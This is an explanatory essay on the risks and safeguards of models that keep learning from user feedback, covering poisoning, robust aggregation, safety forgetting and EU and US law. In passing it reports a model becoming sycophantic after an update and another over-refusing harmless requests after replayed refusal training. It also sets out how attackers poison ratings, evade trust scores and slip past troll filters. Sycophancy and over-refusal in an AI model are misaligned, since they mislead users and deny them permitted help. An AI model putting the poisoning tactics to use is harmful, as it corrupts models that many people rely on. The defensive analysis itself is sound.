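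If a weight update caused the change in behavior and the developer has kept every checkpoint, a binary search can find that update. The developer tests the middle checkpoint of the period, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. For 144 updates, this takes at most eight rounds. If the fault appears in 5% of answers, 200 trials per round are plenty, or 1,600 in total. A fault that appears once in 10,000 answers needs about 30,000 trials per round, or 240,000 in total.

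The search works only if the fault appeared at one update and stayed. If a model loses 0.1 points at each of 144 updates, no single update caused the whole decline. Updates can also interact, as they did when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama on harmless tasks in different orders. The search might then point to the last update alone, even though the damage also depended on earlier ones.

After finding a suspect update, the developer can return to the previous checkpoint and retrain without part of the data, such as one day's ratings or one group of accounts. If the fault disappears, that data probably contributed to it. The developer should repeat each run several times, because the random seed alone can make a large difference, as it did in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

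Testing a model that keeps changing depends on records of which checkpoint served each user, which data and reward function produced it, and which system prompt it ran with. Even with complete records, the developer can't fully determine what would have happened without an early update. Each later batch of training data contains users' reactions to a model already changed by that update, and the developer can't collect the reactions those users would have had to a different model.

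## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Besides testing a model for faults after training, a developer can control whose ratings reach the training data, how much each rating counts and how far an update moves the model, and can release the result gradually. Most of these safeguards sacrifice some honest feedback or some speed, and several work only against the kind of attack their designers had in mind.

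### Caps and trust scores

Suppose a company collects ten million ratings for one round of training. Five million honest users supply 9.9 million of them, and one attacker supplies the other 100,000, or 1%, by submitting 1,000 from each of 100 accounts. If the company trains on only one rating per account, the attacker's share falls to 0.002%, and the attacker would need about 50,000 accounts to get back to 1%.

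The cap also removes about half of the honest ratings, all of them from people who rated more than once. It also has to cover a long enough period. If a loop produces a checkpoint every five hours, a cap of one rating per account per round would still let the same 100 accounts contribute 14,400 ratings a month.

Short rounds also help an attacker who chooses the right moment. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026), which studies systems where participants come and go, points out that a defence depends on the attackers' share of the participants active in a round as well as their overall share. If attackers control 1% of accounts and use all of them in an hour when only 2% of honest users rate anything, they make up about a third of that hour's raters.

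Companies can require a phone number to open an account or ignore ratings from new accounts, but these measures also exclude honest newcomers and people who prefer to stay anonymous.

A trust score is more selective, because it gives more influence to sources with a good record. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a score for notes that a company's coding agents share. Part of it depends on votes, through the formula

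B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

Here v is the number of votes and R is the share that are positive. C is 0.5, the value before anyone votes, and m sets how many votes it takes to move away from that value. A recent note with a working example and caveats starts at 7.0 out of 10. Three favourable votes from agents and one from a person raise it only to 7.71. The formula slows an attacker but doesn't stop one, because with 100 favourable agent votes instead, the same note would reach 8.8. The system therefore also limits each identity to one agent vote and one human vote per note.

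Patient attackers can earn trust before they abuse it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) tested a trust score on an agent that behaved well for 100 operations, then inserted contradictory content for another 100. The agent's score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, while honest agents ended at 0.945. If every operation affected the score, these figures imply that the attacker completed about 30 bad operations before its score fell below 0.5.

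### Separating helpers from trolls

In 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to the public so that the chatbot could learn from conversations. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from helpful users and ignore "trolls".

In their main test, the researchers trained a classifier with 128 million weights to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The training data contained 200 labelled messages from simulated users, about ten from each. Half of the users were trolls, who usually gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and checked whether its predictions matched the labels in the rest. They could then drop the labels that didn't match, drop every label from users whose labels too often differed from the model's predictions,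 or do both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate.

| Filter | Honest users only | Half trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, dropping both worked almost as well as perfect removal. It caught 83% of the bad examples, but nearly half of what it removed was good data. Against "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe, each of these filters did more harm than good. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind.

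Researchers examined 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Considering a person's other messages made it easier to spot poor ones. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot on the filtered data or study whether errors would build up over repeated updates. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's team said it planned to use user-based filters for continual learning.

More recent methods estimate how reliable each rater is by comparing raters with one another. *STABLEVAL* (2026) simulated rating with up to 40% adversarial raters. Dawid–Skene, a method of this kind, kept errors lowest, while simple majority voting became much less accurate. But these methods need several people to rate the same item, and chatbot users mostly rate different answers. A chatbot company would have to compare ratings with a model's predictions instead, as Meta did, and a user who correctly points out a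 mistake that the model often makes would then look like a troll.

### Medians, trimmed means and their limits

Filters are meant to identify attackers, whereas robust aggregation is meant to work without identifying them. Suppose the data from four honest users would change one of the model's weights by 1, 2, 2 and 3, and an attacker's data would change it by −100. The mean is −18.4, so the attacker controls the result. The median, or middle value, is 2, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is about 1.7. A developer can apply either rule to each weight separately. Clipping each user's influence, as differential privacy does, also limits the damage.

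The breakdown point is the share of bad values at which an attacker can push the result as far as they like. It is zero for the mean, since one bad value is enough however many honest ones there are. For the median it is one half, and for a trimmed mean it is the share dropped at each end. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) explains that trimming works because an attacker's value above every honest one is dropped, so the remaining values lie within the honest range. But the developer has to guess the number of attackers, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that the trimmed mean loses its guarantee if the guess is too low.

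A median gives little protection if it weights participants by how much data they have and one of them holds more than half. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested rules with and without such weighting on real medical datasets in which four to six hospitals or regions train a model together. In one dataset, a single clinic held 53.4% of the skin images, so it alone determined the weighted median. When that clinic turned hostile, rules that weighted by data lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy to the attack itself. Rules that counted every clinic equally lost only 2 to 4 points to the attack, but they lost another 7.5 to 10.4 because they no longer had the clinic's honest data.

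A chatbot company has a similar choice. If it counts every rating equally, the people who rate most have the most influence. It can instead give every account equal weight, but then people who control many accounts have more influence.

### Can preference training withstand false ratings?

Raters can distort a model without malice, simply by exaggerating their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each of them, and answer B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater claims that A is worth nothing, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and that rater gets the answer they prefer.

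In the worst case, a single strategic rater can provably make a standard method's result almost arbitrarily bad. But any method under which no rater ever gains by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. The proof of this limit uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method can only follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

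One compromise fits a separate reward model for each rater, takes the median of these models, and chooses the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. Under extra assumptions, raters have little to gain from lying. But each rater has to supply enough ratings to fit a model, which is impossible if raters are capped at one rating each and unrealistic for most chatbot users.

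*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) proves that when RLHF collects ratings as it learns, false ratings add a loss proportional to the number of reversed preferences. The average loss over the whole run is therefore proportional to the share of preferences that are reversed. This is more reassuring than the experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model at every scale. But the proof assumes a simple linear reward, and a model with a small average loss could still learn one planted claim.

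*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a more practical defence. For the simple models in that study, the developer can calculate before training how much damage reversing each preference would do. The method removes the preferences whose reversal would do the most damage, without trying to find out which ones somebody reversed.

The researchers tested trimming on 160,000 preference pairs, 30% of which an attacker had reversed, and measured how far the trained model diverged from one trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the most influential pairs, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is nearly a best case, because trimming removed exactly the pairs the attacker had chosen. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9.3% compared with the same training without it. Trimming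 also discarded 30% of the data, and when fewer preferences were false, it could do more harm than the attack.

### When honest minorities look like attackers

Robust methods give less influence to unusual ratings, including honest ones. Suppose 100 people rate a joke from 0 to 1. Eight of them belong to the group it mocks and give it 0.1, while the other 92 give it 0.8. The mean is 0.74. The median is 0.8, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest tenth of the ratings. Both the median and the trimmed mean erase the group's objection, just as they would erase the ratings of eight trolls.

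The hospital experiments show the same effect. On a heart disease dataset, the rules that counted hospitals equally gave the least weight to the smallest one, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the patients. On the other datasets, they tended to discount larger institutions whose data were unusual.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested common spam filters on two datasets in which the original researchers had already identified the spammers. One covered 123 people who judged whether conversations were harmful, and the other covered 207 crowdworkers who answered questions about their work. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority and kept the spammers. Most spammers answered in much the same pattern as everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. On the crowdworker survey, no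 filter classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of people.

Majority voting can hide safety problems in the same way. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some kinds of content that the majority had labelled safe. Collecting more ratings of each item helps, but *NUTMEG* (2025) found in simulations that a method needs more ratings per item to recover the view of a smaller minority. A company can avoid part of the problem by looking for evidence of coordination, such as hundreds of accounts created on the same day, instead of judging people by their opinions.

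### Replay and repeated safety training

Even honest ratings can make a model forget its safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* compared several ways to prevent this in models with 2 to 7 billion weights, using both harmless and partly harmful training data. One of them, elastic weight consolidation, adds this penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after safety training, and Fᵢ estimates how much safe behaviour depends on that weight. The penalty is large for changing important weights and small for changing the rest. The number λ sets its overall strength.

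The most effective safeguard was replay that trains the new model to match the original model's output on stored safety prompts. This preserves the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Replaying written refusals instead can make a model safer than it was, but it made one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models refuse most harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Replay adds relatively little computation, because it can use far fewer old examples than new ones. Getting the old data may be harder, particularly if it includes chats that users have since deleted. The model can instead generate the examples itself. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), this completely prevented forgetting, though the model had only 2 million weights and its tasks were as simple as adding and sorting digits. Developers of larger models also use this approach. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026)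 describes combining original training data with text from the unmodified model.

Developers can also repeat some safety training before each release. This often restores refusals, but it can leave faults that appear only in particular contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues found with insecure code.

### Should the reference model move?

If the developer replaces the reference model at every release, the penalty for moving away from it limits how much the model changes in each release, but not how far it drifts over many releases.

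Suppose the reward mistakenly gives a harmful answer 0.1 points more than a good one, and β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.5. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(0.1/0.5), or 1.22. With a fixed reference, every release starts from the same original odds. With a moving reference, each release multiplies the odds left by the last one. If the original model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, its share changes as follows:

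| Release | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 36% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 80% |

After n releases, the moving reference has the same effect as training once against the original model with a penalty of β/n.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, when a model drifts from the reference model within one training run, its reward rises steadily while its quality on separate tests falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends keeping the original reference and either strengthening the penalty for drift or stopping earlier.

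But a fixed reference can hold back useful learning. The penalty is especially large for answers that the reference almost never gives. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) raises this problem for DPO. Suppose an old reference gives the name of a new software function once in a billion answers. If the updated model always gives the name, the penalty is β × log(1,000,000,000), or about 2.1 points when β is 0.1, which could outweigh the reward for being right.

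*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also supports moving the reference. In its experiments, resetting the reference during training gave better results than keeping the original and gradually weakening the penalty. The researchers think that resets kept the model near answers that the reward model could score accurately. However, the experiments tested progress towards a fixed goal, not drift over months of changing user feedback. A developer could move the reference for training and still limit how far the model drifts from a much older version.

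### Slow releases and rollback

A test gate blocks any checkpoint that fails a set of tests. Thorough testing is expensive for a model that changes every few hours, though, and a gate can't catch a fault that nobody thought to test for. A staged rollout limits how many people such a fault can reach. The developer might give the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stop if something goes wrong.

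If OpenAI had paused the rollout of the sycophantic GPT-4o update at 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, the update would have reached about 5 million people. But a pause helps only if the developer notices the fault, and the A/B test before that release had not revealed it.

A developer can also keep a random group of users on an old version for several months. Comparing them with everyone else could reveal slow changes in users' behaviour or beliefs that short tests miss. A group of 5 million would include about 17,000 people from a vulnerable minority that makes up one in 300 users. But the group would miss improvements, including safety fixes. No chatbot company appears to have published results from such a group.

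Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint completely reverses a change to the weights, but it doesn't help users who have already followed the model's bad advice or installed its insecure code. It also removes any good changes made since that checkpoint. If a model is updated every five hours and a fault goes unnoticed for three days, the developer has to discard about 14 checkpoints and decide what to do with the ratings from those days, since users were rating a faulty model.

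### Guarantees from ranking systems

Developers of search engines and recommender systems can use a stricter method called safe policy improvement. A policy is the rule for choosing what to show each user. Before releasing a new policy, developers cautiously estimate its performance from old data, and they release it only if the estimate is high enough.

Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, use a lower bound of this form:

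mean(z) − √(2 ln(2/δ) · Var(z) / (n − 1)) − 7 z(max) ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Each z is a reward from the old data, reweighted for the new policy. If the new policy would show a film twice as often as the current one, a click on that film counts twice, though the weights are capped. Var(z) is how much these values vary, z(max) is the largest possible value, n is the number of records and δ is the accepted chance of error.

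Suppose the current policy earns 0.50 per user and the estimate for the new one is 0.52, with a variance of 0.3, a maximum of 2 and δ at 5%. With 1,000 records, the lower bound is 0.46, so the developer shouldn't release the new policy. With 100,000 records, the bound is about 0.515, so the new policy passes.

Kiyohara and colleagues tested their method in a simulation built from a million real film ratings, with 800 existing films and 200 new ones. The new recommendation policy had to perform at least 95% as well as the current one. Their method nearly always met this requirement, while ordinary methods sometimes fell far short. But it hardly ever recommended the new films, because there was no evidence that people would like them. The researchers therefore developed a version that relaxes the requirement over several releases, as good results build up a safety margin.

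In search, the guarantee also depends on assumptions about how people click, for example that they are less likely to notice results lower on the page. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need such assumptions and still limits the harm when users behave adversarially.

These methods would be hard to apply to a chatbot. Its answers contain hundreds of tokens, and the reweighting multiplies together the changes in probability for all of them. If a new model makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, it makes the whole answer about 145 times as likely. A few records could then dominate the estimate, and the lower bound would be too low to be useful.

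The guarantee also covers only the reward, so an update that made a chatbot more flattering could pass a test of user approval by a large margin. If each release has to achieve only 95% of the previous one's performance, 14 releases could cut performance by half without breaking the rule. As with the reference model, the developer needs a fixed baseline to limit the total loss.

### Avoiding shared updates

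A developer can also learn from users without letting their ratings change everyone's model.

| Design | Whom a false rating or note can affect | How to undo it | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text memory | The user, or everyone who shares the notes | Delete the note | Skills that are hard to put into words |
| Add-on for each user | That user | Remove the add-on | Learning across users |
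| Feedback used only to find faults | Nobody directly | Ignore the report | Most of the feedback |

The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that text memory could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes short notes that it will always see and longer documentation that it can look up. In the post's example, a model can read a million tokens at once and needs half of them for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it can work for 50 days before the notes fill the remaining space. By then a new model may be available to inherit the notes and shorten them.

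The author is fairly confident in this argument but hasn't tested the proposed training method. Experiments give mixed support. In the OpenClaw-RL study, stored notes worked about as well as weight updates for single users, but in Fallah and colleagues' study, weight updates helped a chatbot resist attacks and examples in the prompt didn't. Gradient Flow adds that companies pay to process the same stored information in every session. It still expects memory and revised instructions to spread first, with a person approving each change, because these methods are cheap, easy to inspect and reversible.

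Training a separate add-on for each user keeps one person's bad ratings from affecting everyone else, but most people give far too little feedback to train one. Someone who sends ten messages a day and rates 0.1% of the replies gives one rating every 100 days. Each add-on must also be tested separately, and the developer may have to retrain them all when it replaces the main model. For a vulnerable user, an add-on could be more dangerous than a shared update. Because it is trained only on that person's ratings, it can learn to give harmful advice they reward without having to work out which users will reward it, as a shared model must.

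In the most cautious design, user feedback is used to find problems, and experts decide what the model should learn. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice problems that language models miss. With this design, an attacker can waste the experts' time but can't directly reward a false answer.

Human review uses only a tiny part of the feedback. At five minutes per report, checking 1,000 reports a day takes about ten full-time staff and covers 0.01% of ten million daily ratings. The company also has to look beyond complaints, because users seldom report an answer that flatters them.

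## What does the law require of a model that changes after release?

Developers adopt most of these safeguards voluntarily, but laws in the European Union and the United States also impose duties on companies that change a model after release. Lawmakers mostly had in mind a product that a company finishes, tests and then sells, so the laws need a way to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

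### High-risk systems in the EU

Under Article 3, the EU's AI Act covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk, but a company that uses one to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the company legally responsible for it.

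The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to do all they can to stop biased outputs from distorting the systems' later inputs, and to correct any such feedback loops that still arise. They must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

If a retailer retrains a hiring tool on the records of the people the company hired, the new version gets no data on good applicants whom the old version rejected. The provider would have to look for bias from this feedback loop and correct it.

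It is less clear how the poisoning rule applies to dishonest ratings. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit "system vulnerabilities", whereas someone who clicks thumbs-up in bad faith is an authorised user of an ordinary feature. But the article also explicitly mentions attacks on training data, so a court could well decide that false ratings count as poisoning.

### When does learning require a new assessment?

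Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed the change in advance.

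*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, concludes that learning from user feedback can fall within this exception, but only if the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool plans to retrain it monthly on the latest twelve months of applications, and promises in the documentation that no demographic group's accuracy will fall more than two percentage points below its level in the assessed version. A one-point fall would then be a planned change, but a five-point fall would be outside the plan and would probably require a new assessment if it affected compliance.

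CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad plan covers more future changes, so the provider needs fewer new assessments. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the plan before the system starts learning, although regulators can investigate later.

One system's permitted learning can also affect another system. In CERRE's hospital example, software that estimates the risk of surgery gets a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A separate ward alarm uses the same risk estimate to set its sensitivity. If the update moves a patient from high to low risk, the alarm will alert staff only after a larger change in vital signs. The alarm may become less reliable even though its provider hasn't changed it and neither system has had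 a substantial modification.

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its analysis in June 2026. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and don't qualify. It names training on new human feedback as one change that may alter a system's risks.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Companies don't yet have to follow these high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

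| High-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed |

The exemption for older systems lasts as long as the design stays the same, but it is unclear whether retraining on new data changes a system's design. If it doesn't, a company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and let it learn from its users for years without having to meet Article 15.

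### General-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and for companies that build on the model. If training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

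Under the European Commission's AI Act guidelines, an update by the original developer doesn't create a new model. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run and includes everything the developer does to it afterwards (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). On this reading, GPT-4o remained one model through OpenAI's five major updates in about a year.

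The developer's duties continue through the model's whole lifecycle. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks throughout. The developer therefore can't rely indefinitely on tests of an old checkpoint, although frequent updates don't each trigger a formal assessment like the one for high-risk systems.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, or by other adequate means. The Omnibus clarifies that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. A company that updates its model every few hours would still have to be able to show that its risk assessment fits the version in use.

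A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new model. The main test in the European Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that fine-tuning has changed models' capabilities considerably with far less compute. In the GPT-4o experiments, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made the model misbehave on unrelated subjects. This supports the objection, since compute was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour would change.

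The same update can also have different legal effects for different companies. In another of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The newer version may be part of the same lifecycle for the model's developer, but it could be a substantial modification for the tool's provider if the original assessment didn't anticipate it. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs. The agreement could guarantee advance notice of updates, or access to a checkpoint that doesn't change.

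The status of A/B tests is also unsettled. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". CERRE notes that high-risk systems have a regulated procedure for such tests, whereas general-purpose models seem to have none. It warns that counting every outside test as a release would burden developers, but that a very generous exemption would weaken the Act.

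### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets companies plan changes in advance, but it reviews the plan itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a maker of an AI-enabled medical device describe three things:

- the changes it plans to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
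- what effects they could have, including on safety

The FDA reviews this plan as part of the application to sell the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

For example, the maker of software that examines photographs of moles for signs of melanoma might plan to retrain it every three months on new photographs from the same types of camera. Each version would have to detect at least 95% of the melanomas in a fixed set of test images, without a large fall in accuracy for any skin tone. The plan would cover retraining within those limits, but not using the software to diagnose a different disease or releasing a version that detected only 93% of the melanomas.

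This method would suit Cursor's Tab better than a general chatbot. Tab has one task, and its developer can measure how often programmers accept its suggestions. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so nobody could list all the ways its answers might change or define a correct result for each.

A chatbot company could still specify the process for updating its model. Its plan might limit the reward weight on user approval, cap the number of ratings from each account, list the tests that every checkpoint must pass and set a maximum distance from a fixed baseline. But a regulator who approved such a plan would rely on the tests to cover the right harms. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic would probably have met the requirements of a plan based on OpenAI's tests at the time, because none of them measured sycophancy.

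A plan could still have helped OpenAI if it had required delaying a release when expert testers had unexplained concerns, however well the A/B test went.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*), requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This duty is already in effect, according to the National Law Review. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company revisits and updates it (Mayer Brown, 2025).

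The term "substantially modified" is hard to apply to a model that changes in small steps. A hundred minor updates could together make the model much better at hacking without any one of them requiring a new report, unless the developer compares each version with the one covered by the last report.

The law also targets a narrow set of harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes these as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model that gradually becomes more flattering, or gives harmful advice to a few vulnerable users, would usually fall outside that definition.

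### Who is responsible for what a model learns?

Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that continual learning would undermine rules designed for fixed models. The AI Act and SB 53, for example, both use training compute to decide which models need the most attention. If a model gains abilities during use, its original training compute becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do, and an audit before release becomes less informative. If each user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models to regulate as users.

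Some experts favour regulating AI companies' general practices instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach as well, because important changes would happen after the model had left the company's control.

Liability would also become harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the resulting tool, which learns from the agent's work and begins to discriminate illegally against clients without the agent intending it.

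There is a case for holding each of them responsible. The agent's behaviour caused the change, but the agent probably couldn't have predicted or detected it. The developer understands the model best, but it released a model that didn't discriminate and had no control over how it changed afterwards. The software company adapted the model to an industry where discrimination is a known danger. If it also chose to let the tool learn from each agent, it could have limited that learning or tested the agents' copies regularly. That makes the case against the software company the strongest, though Wilf-Townsend leaves the question open.

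The AI Act wouldn't fully settle the matter, even if the tool counted as high-risk. The software company would be the provider, but CERRE explains that anyone else who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. If the agent's use took the tool beyond its planned limits, the agent's firm might take on a provider's duties without realising it. It is unclear whether merely using a tool that learns counts as modifying it. These rules decide who has to comply with the Act, so a client seeking compensation would have to rely on other laws.

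Wilf-Townsend considers several responses, such as monitoring models continuously, giving users more legal responsibility, and regulating how developers let their models change. Each has drawbacks. For example, monitoring every user's copy could expose private conversations, and limits on learning could prevent useful improvements.

Most of these problems arise when each user's copy learns separately. Suppose the software company instead collected feedback from 1,000 insurance agents, trained one new checkpoint and released it to all of them. The company would choose the data, the reward and the tests, and could block the release. No single agent would have much control over the result. Regulators would have one checkpoint to examine instead of 1,000, and the company would be the obvious party to hold responsible, even if some agents gave biased feedback.

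Wilf-Townsend mentions that Cursor updates Tab several times a day, but Cursor's loop is centralised in this way. The law is hard to apply there mainly because the model changes quickly and its past behaviour is hard to prove. A rejected client would have to show that the tool discriminated on the day of the decision, when a different checkpoint may have been in use, and only the company would have the records to show which one.
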